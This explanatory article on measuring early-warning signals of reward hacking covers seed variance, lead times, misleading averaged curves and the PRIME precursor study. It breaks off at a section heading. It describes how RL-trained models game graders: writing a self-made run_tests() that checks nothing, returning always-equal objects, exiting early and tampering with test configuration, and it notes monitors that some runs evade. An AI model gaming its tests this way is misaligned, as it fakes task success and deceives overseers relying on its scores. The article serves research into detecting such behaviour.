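# Seed variance and small-sample statistics in judging early-warning signals of reward hacking

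## What a training seed is and what it means for a signal to lead

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a numerical reward. The model exploits a flaw in the scoring to score highly without doing the intended task. Researchers have proposed early-warning signals, which are measurements that seem to change during training before the hacking becomes established. The evidence for such a signal is usually a few training runs, often between three and ten. Each run has a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random generators, and two runs with otherwise identical settings can end differently when only the seed changes. The claim that a signal comes before hacking therefore covers every run those settings could produce, although the evidence comes from only a few of them.

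### How a model comes to overwrite its own tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning as the study of how an agent can learn, by interacting with its environment, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises its expected reward. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model and an action is a piece of text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and a weight update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want but can seldom measure directly.

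Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small models on 992 programming puzzles with a known hole in the grading. The prompt mentions a function called run_tests() that will evaluate the solution but never shows it, so the model can write its own. The reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own run_tests(). One puzzle asks for the largest number that three integers can form when their binary digits are joined end to end. A correct program earns 3.5, but so does a program that always returns 0, followed by a run_tests() that checks nothing. An honest attempt that compiles but fails the real tests earns 0.5.

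The training algorithm compares each answer with the others for the same puzzle, sixteen of them by default. If fifteen are honest failures and one is a hack, the average reward is about 0.69. The hack's reward is far above that average, so the update makes hacks more likely next time. A real solution in its place would have been reinforced exactly as much. Larger software tasks, where hidden tests grade a change to a whole code repository, have the same weakness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting the tests, special-casing their inputs and exiting early with a success status among the known hacks.

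The *hack rate* is the share of a model's sampled outputs at a given training step that are hacks. Papers define a hack differently. Deng and colleagues count a working solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function, because the model still attempted to hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, score every program on both the flawed tests used in training and a complete set, and call it a hack when it passes at least 80% of the flawed tests and fewer than 10% of the complete set.

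*Onset* is the first step at which the hack rate meets a threshold fixed in advance. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at one half, while Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least one quarter at two evaluations in a row. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied twelve pairs of thresholds to each of their runs, and the onset in one run ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the pair.

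A *precursor* is the proposed signal, and the *alarm* is the first step at which it crosses its own threshold. To compute their precursor, Beigi and colleagues show the model a fixed set of hacked programs at each checkpoint and ask whether each one is correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might get past the test. Two other models grade the replies, and the precursor is the share of programs for which all three replies score at least 4 out of 5. It crossed 0.35 near step 124, and onset came near step 164. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* instead tries to estimate the probability of an exploit while exploits are still too rare for ordinary sampling to find.

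*Lead time* is the onset step minus the alarm step within the same run, so it is negative when the alarm comes after onset. Beigi and colleagues' figures give a lead time of 40 steps.

### What the seed changes

A computer generates random numbers with a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value, so the same seed gives the same sequence. A *run* is one complete training of one model with one seed. The *recipe* is everything about the run except the seed, including the starting model, data, reward and settings.

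The random numbers affect a run at several points, including the order of the training problems and the choice of each word the model writes. During training the model samples each word from its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so chance affects when it first hacks. If a model rigs its tests once in a thousand answers, a step with 256 answers, the default for Deng and colleagues, has about a 23% chance of containing a hack. At that rate, about one run in thirteen would go ten steps without any. Training reinforces whatever turns up, so these early differences compound. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a cascading effect, in which a small difference in early experience changes the policy, and the changed policy then gathers different experience.

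Initial weights are a third source of randomness in some runs. The game-playing agents in that study began as random networks. A language model normally enters reinforcement learning with weights from earlier training, which are part of the recipe. However, LoRA, a popular shortcut, adds small new matrices and starts some of them at random. Environments can also be random, as when a simulated website or game opens in a different state each time. A grader that runs fixed tests on a program adds little or no randomness.

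Even a fixed seed does not guarantee a repeatable run, because computers round, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a sum that differs in the last digit from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. Graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in varying orders, depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together. *AgriManager* (2026) notes of its own agents that when two words are almost equally likely, a different processor or driver can change which one is chosen, and everything after it diverges. Nagarajan and colleagues trained five agents on the video game Breakout with every source of randomness under control, and all five came out identical. When they let only the processor's arithmetic vary, the final scores varied by about 12% of their mean. Language-model training has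 another source of such differences, since it often generates answers with one software system and computes updates with another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) aims to remove this mismatch.

Studies also differ in which sources of randomness they vary across "seeds". The three training runs in *LODESTAR* (2026) differ only in the seed that groups and orders the training questions. Deng and colleagues instead treat a new random order as a new recipe, and they repeat each test recipe ten times with its order fixed. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of vision-language models outside reinforcement learning, the seed changed the initial weights but never reached the program that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The spread across runs reflects only the sources of randomness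 that varied between them. Ten repeats of one data order show how much results vary under that order, and reshuffling could move the onset further.

Which source varies may not matter much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly as much spread as changing both. But that spread was in the final loss of a model learning to predict text, and the step at which hacking begins may behave differently.

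The training run is the unit to count, whatever varies between runs. Resuming an interrupted run does not create a second one, as *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) states for its own training logs. Collecting more test answers does not create one either. A thousand extra outputs give a more precise hack rate for the model that wrote them, but they don't show what another seed would have done. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separates these two errors for a benchmark of 1,000 questions and puts the variation between training runs at roughly twice the error from the choice of questions.

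### Ten runs and the terms for describing them

Take an invented recipe, trained under ten seeds for 300 steps each.

| Run | Alarm step | Onset step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| 2 | 95 | 120 | 25 |
| 3 | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| 4 | 130 | 140 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 145 | 35 |
| 6 | 190 | 175 | −15 |
| 7 | 180 | 230 | 50 |
| 8 | 135 | 170 | 35 |
| 9 | 205 | none by 300 | unknown |
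| 10 | none by 300 | none by 300 | unknown |

Runs 9 and 10 are *censored*, meaning that they ended before any onset, so we know only that their onset is later than step 300. The other eight lead times are a *sample*, a few draws from all the lead times that this recipe could produce in runs that hack. Their mean is 30 steps. Their *standard deviation*, which measures how far a single run's lead time typically is from the mean, is 23.6 steps. More runs would give a better estimate of this spread but would not reduce it, because the spread is a property of the recipe.

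The *standard error* describes the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 23.6/√8, or 8.3 steps, so it shrinks as runs are added. A *confidence interval* is a range for the true mean, calculated as the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. With eight runs, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.36, which gives an interval from 10 to 50 steps. Smaller samples give wider intervals because both the standard error and the multiplier are larger. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the multiplier as 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three.

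The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated use. If many teams each trained eight hacking runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*, which can fall below 95% when a few rare runs behave very differently from the rest. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with a learning algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. A sample of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time. In one such sample, four of the intervals they tried missed the true average. A precursor whose alarm comes far too late in one run out of twenty would often look reliable in ten runs for the same reason.

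A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If the true mean lead were zero and lead times followed a bell curve, about 0.9% of experiments would produce a sample mean at least this many standard errors from zero in either direction, so p is 0.009. *Power*, which is calculated when planning a study, is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a stated size. If the true mean lead were 20 steps and the standard deviation 24, the usual test, which requires p below 0.05, would detect the lead about half the time with eight hacking runs and about one time in seven with three. A small study that finds no lead is therefore weak evidence that no lead exists.

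### Four claims inside "the signal leads hacking"

The p-value of 0.009 seems to favor the invented precursor, but it applies only to the mean. "The signal leads hacking" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own statistic.

| Claim | Statistic | Result in the eight hacking runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| It leads on average | Mean lead time | 30 steps (10 to 50) |
| It leads in most runs | Share of runs with a positive lead time | 7 of 8 (47% to nearly 100%) |
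| It leads by enough steps to act | Share of runs that lead by the number of steps needed, here 20 | 6 of 8 (35% to 97%) |
| It will lead in the next run | Prediction interval for one new lead time | 29 steps late to 89 steps early |

Only the first claim comes out well. Seven early alarms out of eight sounds like "most", yet the interval still reaches below one half.

One of the first two claims can also be true while the other is false. If one alarm comes 200 steps early and four come 5 steps late, the mean lead is 36 steps, but the signal fails to lead in four of the five runs. If nine alarms come 2 steps early and one comes 100 steps late, the signal leads in 90% of runs, but its mean lead is negative. Readers cannot tell from a published average which pattern produced it. Beigi and colleagues read their 40-step lead from curves averaged over runs, so it is evidence only about the first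 of the four claims.

The third claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies how many steps of lead are enough, which depends on how the developers plan to use the warning. A script that halts training automatically may need one step. A person who has to notice the alarm, read some outputs and repair the grader needs as many steps as training completes in that time, so an alarm 10 steps ahead, as in run 4, may come too late to help.

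A developer monitoring a new run relies on the fourth claim, which concerns *reliability*, the probability that the alarm precedes onset in a new run that hacks. A precursor with a reliability of 60% leads in most runs but still gives no warning before onset in two hacking runs out of five. The prediction interval in the table shows the same problem in steps. It includes the spread of single runs as well as the uncertainty of the mean, so it stays wide however many seeds a team uses. With a standard deviation near 24 steps and a mean lead of 30, even a thousand runs would give an interval from about 17 steps after onset to 77 steps before it. Patterson and colleagues recommend the related tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a stated share of all runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Either interval applies to the next run only if that run follows the same recipe.

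## How widely results differ between seeds

The lead times of the ten invented runs have a standard deviation of 23.6 steps, but the spread in real training may be different. Researchers have measured the spread between seeds mostly for final scores, where it ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than any of the improvements under study. Reward hacking can vary even more, since one run may hardly hack while another run of the same recipe hacks half the time.

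### Ten runs of one recipe that looked like two methods

The best-known warning comes from a 2017 experiment by Henderson and colleagues. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a widely used algorithm at the time, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five, averaged the learning curves within each group, and compared the groups with a t-test, which expresses the difference between two means in standard errors. They got t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. When only chance separates two groups, a p-value that small should appear about once in 600 comparisons.

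If someone had labeled one group "baseline" and the other "new method", these figures would have looked like strong evidence for the new method, even though no new method existed. Five runs per group was not unusually few, since Henderson and colleagues cite papers that averaged fewer than five.

But we cannot tell from the experiment how often this happens. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the description of the experiment includes no rule for choosing among them. On average, about six of the 126 splits would reach p < 0.05 by chance alone. Grouping the five best runs together gives the largest difference, so the p-value has its usual meaning only if the split was random.

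The test is also hard to interpret because Henderson and colleagues averaged it over the whole learning curve. In a single comparison of five scores with five others, a t of −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002, so the published t and p do not describe any one comparison. The many points on a long curve add little evidence, because a run that gets ahead early often stays ahead.

Their other experiments give a better idea of how large the spread was. They trained each algorithm with five seeds per task and estimated 95% intervals for the mean reward with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times. On a hopping robot, the interval was 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO and 607 to 2,370 for DDPG, so five seeds gave a much more precise estimate for TRPO.

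Henderson and colleagues also criticized papers that trained several runs and averaged only the best few. They did not run an experiment on this, but the effect can be calculated. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. In the invented set, keeping the best five of the eight lead times raises the mean from 30 to 44 steps and cuts the standard deviation from 23.6 to 10.8. This selection also drops run 6, the only one whose alarm came late.

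Results on simulated tasks still vary a great deal between seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 seeds in each of eight environments. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals of competing methods overlapped for most of training, so their ranking remained unclear. *CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to estimate an average score, but they can still miss a rare failure.

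### Retraining a model and retesting it

Language models have a second source of spread, which people easily confuse with the first. A trained model samples its answers, so its score can vary across repeated runs of the same test. Papers often call these runs "seeds" too, although the model isn't retrained between them.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this evaluation spread alone by testing nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on two competition sets of 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst tests, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, the spread was large enough to undermine published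 claims, because the gains that several recent methods had reported over one small model all fell within the range of that model's own scores.

More testing reduces this kind of spread. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten tests of each model. The formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows how far this helps:

variance between measured scores = training variance + evaluation variance ÷ number of tests per run

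Suppose retraining gives a standard deviation of 4 points and retesting the same model gives 6. Testing each run once then gives scores with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Averaging ten tests per run lowers it to 4.4, but more tests can't lower it below 4.

For reward hacking, evaluation spread is usually the smaller problem. If a model hacks half the time, the hack rate measured on 256 independent outputs has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. That is far too small to make a clean run look like a hacking one, but it can shift the step at which the measured rate first crosses a threshold.

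### How much retraining changes a language model

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how badly a team can misjudge the training spread. The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek by having it imitate written examples, without reinforcement learning. For weeks they compared training data and schedules using the scores of single runs. When they then retrained one recipe under new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The model always chose its most likely next word during the test, so random sampling could not explain the gap.

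The three scores spanned 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one effect, of 6.9 points, because it was based on 15 separately trained models. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Chance alone can therefore easily produce a 6-point improvement from one run to another.

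Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for a standard deviation estimated from three runs. With any three runs from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one.

Scores were much steadier in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs under several rewards. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser ones used only tests with short inputs, which a program can pass even if it is too slow for larger inputs. For three of these rewards, the researchers trained three seeds each. After 6,000 steps, the pass rate on a separate benchmark was 61.7% (standard deviation 0.5 points)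 for the loosest of the three and 61.6% (standard deviation 0.2 points) for the strictest.

The standard deviation was about half a point or less under all three rewards, which is stronger evidence of a small spread than three runs alone would be. If the true spread is the same for each reward, the nine runs together put its upper limit near 1.1 points, though they provide less evidence about rare failures.

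The rates of both kinds of failure varied more between seeds than the pass rate did. On hard problems, 49.0% of programs gave wrong answers or crashed under the strictest of the three rewards, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The exploit, writing programs too slow or too memory-hungry for the full tests, accounted for 17.3% of programs under the loosest reward, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and 8.7% under the strictest, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. This difference between the rewards was several times the spread between seeds, so three seeds were enough to establish it.

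The spread between seeds also varies among smaller models. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI coding agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model to improve its results in five subjects, so some of the spread may come from the agents' decisions. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reported a much smaller spread after retraining two versions of a half-billion-parameter model with two new seeds each. Each version's original run scored within 0.15 points of the average of its new runs, while the versions differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points, so a single seed would have been enough to compare them correctly.

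| Study | Training | Measure | Standard deviation across three seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Imitation of examples, 35B | Accuracy | 4.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32B | Pass rate | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32B | Wrong answers and crashes on hard problems | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7B | Pass rate | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
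| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Training directed by AI agents, 4B | Accuracy in five subjects | 0.7 to 6.9 |

The 32B and 35B models are at opposite ends of the range, so model size alone does not explain how much results differ between seeds. The choice of measure matters at least as much. In the three Greek runs, the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore cannot assume that a seed spread measured for accuracy also holds for a precursor or for the onset of hacking.

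Changing the seed can even reverse a finding. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation after writing out its reasoning. To test whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers cut it off halfway in one condition and replaced it with neutral filler in another. If the content matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting the reasoning off. Before reinforcement learning, the difference was +12.6 percentage points. After training with a reward for accuracy, it was +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points across the three seeds.

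Each of those three results was statistically significant, with p at 0.02 or below. The p-values were valid for judging whether one particular trained model would behave the same way on more conversations, but not whether the reward produces that behavior. A second reward, meant to make the reasoning more faithful, gave +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3. Its average is 5.6 points higher than the accuracy reward's, but the accuracy runs alone have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The researchers decided to count training runs rather than conversations when they compared rewards.

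*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train language models, draws a similar distinction. It accepts a single seed for a well-measured property of one system, such as how fast it generates text, but not for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or for any claim that a method is stable across runs. The last category would include a claim about a precursor's reliability.

### Why hacking often ends at one of two levels

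A benchmark of defenses against reward hacking, published in December 2025, measured hack rates across three seeds for each setting. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding puzzles with the same run_tests() loophole that Deng and colleagues studied. Without a defense, every run learned to hack. When a monitor penalized or removed suspected hacks, most runs either avoided hacking or reached a hack rate of 40% to 60%.

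One setting averaged a 15% hack rate, but only one of its three runs learned to hack. If the other two were near zero, that run must have been near 45%. Some kinds of defense failure appeared in only one or two runs, so a team running one seed per setting could easily have missed them.

Outcomes split like this because hacking reinforces itself. When a model produces more hacks, the next update can reward more of them. Deng and colleagues also model how rewarding a hack on one puzzle makes hacks more likely on others.

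To see how strong this feedback is, suppose every answer is either a hack, which earns a high reward, or an honest failure, which earns a low one, and let *p* be the hack rate. GRPO, the algorithm that Deng and colleagues use, subtracts the puzzle's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of that puzzle's rewards. On average, an update then raises the log-odds of hacking, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an amount proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the hack rate grows at a speed proportional to (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5.

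By this formula, the hack rate rises about 850 times as fast at 10% as it does at 0.1%. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes more than five times as long as going from 10% to 90%. A run therefore spends most of its time with very little hacking and then moves quickly from 10% to 90%, so few runs will be in that range when training stops.

Chance matters most during the slow early phase, when a run that happens to sample several hacks close together can start hacking frequently long before the others. Correct solutions can limit hacking, because a hack gains nothing over them when both earn the full reward. Hacking therefore has less of an advantage in a run that learns to solve the puzzles early.

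A defense that penalizes hacks adds a tipping point. Each update makes hacks rarer if penalties push their average reward below the average for the puzzle, and more common if enough hacks escape the penalty to keep their average above it. Near this point, a small difference in what two runs sample can move them in opposite directions.

Statisticians call a distribution with two separate peaks *bimodal*. Such distributions also occur outside reward hacking. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, runs that differed only in their seed split into one group that did well and another that did poorly. The Greek scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 might come from a similar pattern, with an occasional bad run, but three runs are too few to tell.

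A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. If the three hack rates in the setting with the 15% average were 45%, 0% and 0%, the standard deviation would be 26 points, and the usual 95% interval for the mean would go from −50% to 80%, although a hack rate cannot be negative. From the mean, a reader would also expect a model that cheats occasionally, when in fact two models would not have cheated at all and the third would have cheated on nearly half its answers.

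The standard deviation can also be far too small. If a recipe breaks out in a third of its runs on average, all three seeds will stay clean about 30% of the time. The team would then report a hack rate of zero with no spread, for a recipe that often fails. Reporting the number of runs that broke out and the hack rate in each is more informative, here one run out of three at about 45%.

Bimodal outcomes also reduce the evidence about a precursor, because only a run that hacks has a lead time. With that same recipe, three seeds would produce one lead time on average, and none 30% of the time. Even the runs that hack can start hacking at very different steps.

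## Reducing each run to one lead time

Runs of the same recipe can begin hacking at very different steps, so an alarm at step 150 may be early in one run and late in another. A study of a precursor therefore has to compare each alarm with the onset of hacking in the same run. This gives one number per run, the lead time from alarm to onset. Eight runs that hack give eight data points, however many checkpoints the team saved from each.

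### From training curves to a table

The procedure has five steps.

1. Before training, choose the hack-rate threshold that defines onset, the precursor threshold that defines an alarm, and a rule for deciding when a noisy curve has crossed either one.
2. Find the onset in each run.
3. Search the whole run for the alarm, including the steps after onset.
4. Subtract the alarm step from the onset step.
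5. Enter the alarm, the onset and the lead time in a table with one row per run.

The search for the alarm is the easiest step to get wrong. If the search stops at onset, a late alarm is counted as missing, and the remaining lead times can never be negative. The search also has to return the first crossing, even if the signal falls back and crosses again, because picking the crossing that seems most closely connected with the hacking means choosing the lead time by eye.

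Deng and colleagues do only the onset part of this procedure. They record the hack rate at every training step, take one onset from each run, and use the median as the recipe's typical onset. They have no alarm time to subtract, because they try to predict onset before training starts.

A second invented recipe has more uneven lead times than the first. A team runs it with ten seeds for 400 steps each and measures both curves every 10 steps.

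| Run | Alarm step | Onset step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 2 | 110 | 140 | 30 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 10 |
| 4 | 120 | 170 | 50 |
| 5 | 170 | 180 | 10 |
| 6 | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| 7 | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| 8 | 200 | 320 | 120 |
| 9 | 260 | none by 400 | unknown |
| 10 | none by 400 | none by 400 | unknown |

The eight known lead times have a mean of 39 steps and a median of 35. Without run 8, the mean would be 27 steps. Runs 9 and 10 have no lead time yet, but their rows remain because dropping them can bias the results.

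### Checkpoint spacing and noisy crossings

If a team measures every *k* steps, a crossing can happen up to *k* steps before the checkpoint that first reveals it. The recorded alarm and the recorded onset can both be late by this amount, and the two errors partly cancel in the subtraction:

recorded lead − *k* < true lead < recorded lead + *k*

In the invented set, *k* is 10, so the recorded lead of 10 steps in run 3 means a true lead between 0 and 20, and the −10 in run 7 means a true lead between −20 and 0. If both curves share the same checkpoints and cross cleanly, the checkpoint spacing cannot make a late alarm look early.

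But it can hide the difference between them. Suppose the steps in the table are exact but the team had measured only every 50 steps. Runs 2, 3, 5 and 7 would then all have a recorded lead of zero, because the alarm and the onset would first appear at the same checkpoint, even though three of those alarms were early and one was late.

Measuring the hack rate and the precursor at different intervals biases the lead time. The hack rate is often available at every step, because training already produces the outputs, while the precursor may need a separate test every 20 steps. The recorded onset is then exact, but the alarm is about 10 steps late on average, so the recorded lead is about 10 steps too short. That shorter lead is still the relevant one for a developer who will also test every 20 steps. If the team instead tests the precursor at every step and the hack rate every 20, the recorded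 lead is about 10 steps too long.

Some teams, such as EleutherAI in its study of reward hacking indicators, space their checkpoints more widely as training goes on. In that study, the average exploit rate was 6.6% at checkpoint 44 and 35% at the next checkpoint, 76. The rate crossed a 10% threshold somewhere between the two, but there is no way to tell from the data exactly where.

Noise can also make a useless precursor appear to give early warning. Suppose a precursor has nothing to do with hacking, and 5% of its readings exceed the threshold by chance. Run 8 has 31 readings before its onset at step 320, so there is an 80% chance of at least one false crossing. The table would then show an alarm with a positive lead. Noisier signals cross sooner, so they would appear to give more warning.

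A common remedy is to require two consecutive readings above the threshold. In this example, it would reduce the chance of a false early alarm from 80% to about 7% if the noise in successive readings is independent. Beigi and colleagues use such a rule for the onset of hacking but count a single crossing of the precursor's threshold as an alarm. On noisy curves from single runs, this difference would tend to lengthen the lead, because noise could produce a false alarm more easily than a false onset.

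Under this rule, the alarm's proper date is the second reading, because someone watching the run cannot know about the alarm before then. An analyst establishes onset in hindsight and may date it to the first reading. In the invented set, dating the alarm to the first reading would overstate the lead time by 10 steps.

Smoothing raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues average each curve over five steps, including the two after the step in question. This works for finding an onset in hindsight, but a live alarm can average only the current and earlier readings. Wang and colleagues also skip any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring outputs when they compute how many of those outputs use the shortcut.

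Under any of these rules, the lead time still depends on the threshold. Among the six runs that hacked in Wang and colleagues' study, changing the thresholds moved the onset by 14 steps or fewer in four, by 46 in another and by 142 in the last. In that last run, the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers. A slightly different definition of onset could eliminate a 40-step lead in such a run.

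### Why averaged curves mislead

Many papers average the curves of all runs before looking for the two crossings. Five more invented runs illustrate how this can go wrong. In each run, the precursor jumps from 0 to 1 at the alarm, and the hack rate jumps from 0 to 1 at onset.

| Run | Alarm step | Onset step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| C | 150 | 140 | −10 |
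| D | 170 | 160 | −10 |
| E | 190 | 180 | −10 |

The thresholds in this example are 0.35 for the precursor and 0.25 for the hack rate. The averaged precursor reaches 0.2 at step 40, when run A jumps, and crosses its threshold at step 60, when run B jumps and the average reaches 0.4. The averaged hack rate reaches 0.2 at step 100 and crosses its threshold at step 120, when it reaches 0.4. The averaged curves therefore show a lead of 60 steps, although the alarm was late in three of the five runs and the mean lead across runs was only 18 steps.

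The error arises because, when every run jumps from 0 to 1, an averaged hack rate of 0.4 means only that two runs out of five have started hacking. The crossing times therefore depend only on the earliest alarms and the earliest onsets. If both thresholds were 0.5, the averaged precursor would cross at step 150 and the averaged hack rate at step 140, so the 60-step lead would become a 10-step delay even though no lead time in the table would change.

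Averaging also discards which alarm belongs to which run. If we shuffle the five alarms among the five runs, the number of runs with an early alarm can be anywhere from two to four. Both averaged curves stay the same, so no choice of thresholds can recover the pairing from them.

Psychologists have long known a version of this problem, in which averaging across learners makes sudden improvement look gradual. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at a different time, and the averaged curve rose gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that such averaging helped convince neuroscientists that animals learn slowly. They also blame averaging within a training session, which can hide a sudden change in a single animal. Heavy smoothing can likewise hide a sudden change in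 a training run.

Both papers recommend aligning the individual curves at the point where each learner meets a criterion, then averaging them. For training runs, that point would be onset. This method shows the shape of a typical transition better, but it exaggerates the jump because chance fluctuations help put the reading just before onset below the threshold and the reading at onset at or above it. Smith and Ell simulated this effect and found it negligible for the large jumps in their human data, from about 55% to 96% correct. It could matter more for a hack rate that rises slowly past 25%.

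Aligning the runs at onset before averaging also gives a misleading lead time. If we align runs A to E this way, the averaged precursor rises to 0.4 at 60 steps before onset, because runs A and B jump there. This crosses a threshold of 0.35, so the precursor still appears to lead by 60 steps. The three late alarms appear only as a second jump in the average 10 steps after onset, which doesn't change when the first crossing occurs.

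Plotting every run avoids these problems. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows all five seeds separately for this reason. Some of its training paths were individually stable but settled in different places, so an average with error bars would have shown more variability than any single path. Showing one "representative" run is a poor substitute because the result depends on who chooses the run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the researchers could easily find some seeds for which ability jumped as models grew and others for which it improved smoothly.

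### The 40-step lead in the PRIME study

Beigi and colleagues took their 40-step lead from averaged curves. They call their precursor PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the tests had three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or tamper with the file that configures them.

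In an audit, the two language models that graded the answers used to compute the precursor agreed on 94% of the high-or-low labels, and human graders agreed with them on 92%. Disagreement between graders is therefore unlikely to be the main source of uncertainty about the lead time.

The size of the lead depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. With a threshold of 0.25, the three parts of the score crossed separately:

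| Signal | Threshold | Crossing | Steps before onset at 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 0.25 | 27 | 137 |
| Predicting whether the flawed tests accept it | 0.25 | 47 | 117 |
| Explaining how it gets past the tests | 0.25 | 103 | 61 |
| All three together | 0.35 | 124 | 40 |

The lead time also depends on the combined score's threshold. In Beigi and colleagues' forecasting curves, hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was about 0.15, about 40 at 0.35 and about 20 at 0.55. They call 0.35 a descriptive threshold and report that the precursor still comes first at nearby values. Their evidence that the precursor comes first is therefore stronger than their evidence that it leads by 40 steps.

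But even the order is known only for the average. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds or runs behind the averaged curves, or the lead time of any individual run. A 40-step lead could mean that every run had about 40 steps of warning, or it could come from a pattern like that of runs A to E, in which most alarms were late. The hack rate settled near 65%, so the individual curves were probably less extreme than jumps from 0 to 1, but averaging could still hide late alarms.

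Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns corresponding to the signal from the model's internal activity. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks without an exploitable test barely changed. This suggests that the model uses something related to the precursor when it hacks, but it does not show how often the alarm would come in time.

Another experiment shows that the precursor score can stay high after hacking has mostly stopped. The researchers copied the model at about step 180, after hacking had begun, and continued training the copy with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout. When the researchers restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking reached the onset threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The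 score may therefore measure how ready a model is to hack, which would make it useful even when the model is behaving well.

They also tested whether the precursor predicts later hacking better than the current hack rate does. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by precursor score and current hack rate, then compared their hack rates 20 steps later. Checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5% but a high precursor score averaged a later rate of 37%, while those with a current rate of 15% to 30% but a low score averaged 25%. The same pattern held at every level of current hacking, which is encouraging, although both measures also tend to rise during training.

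### Why 200 checkpoints are not 200 observations

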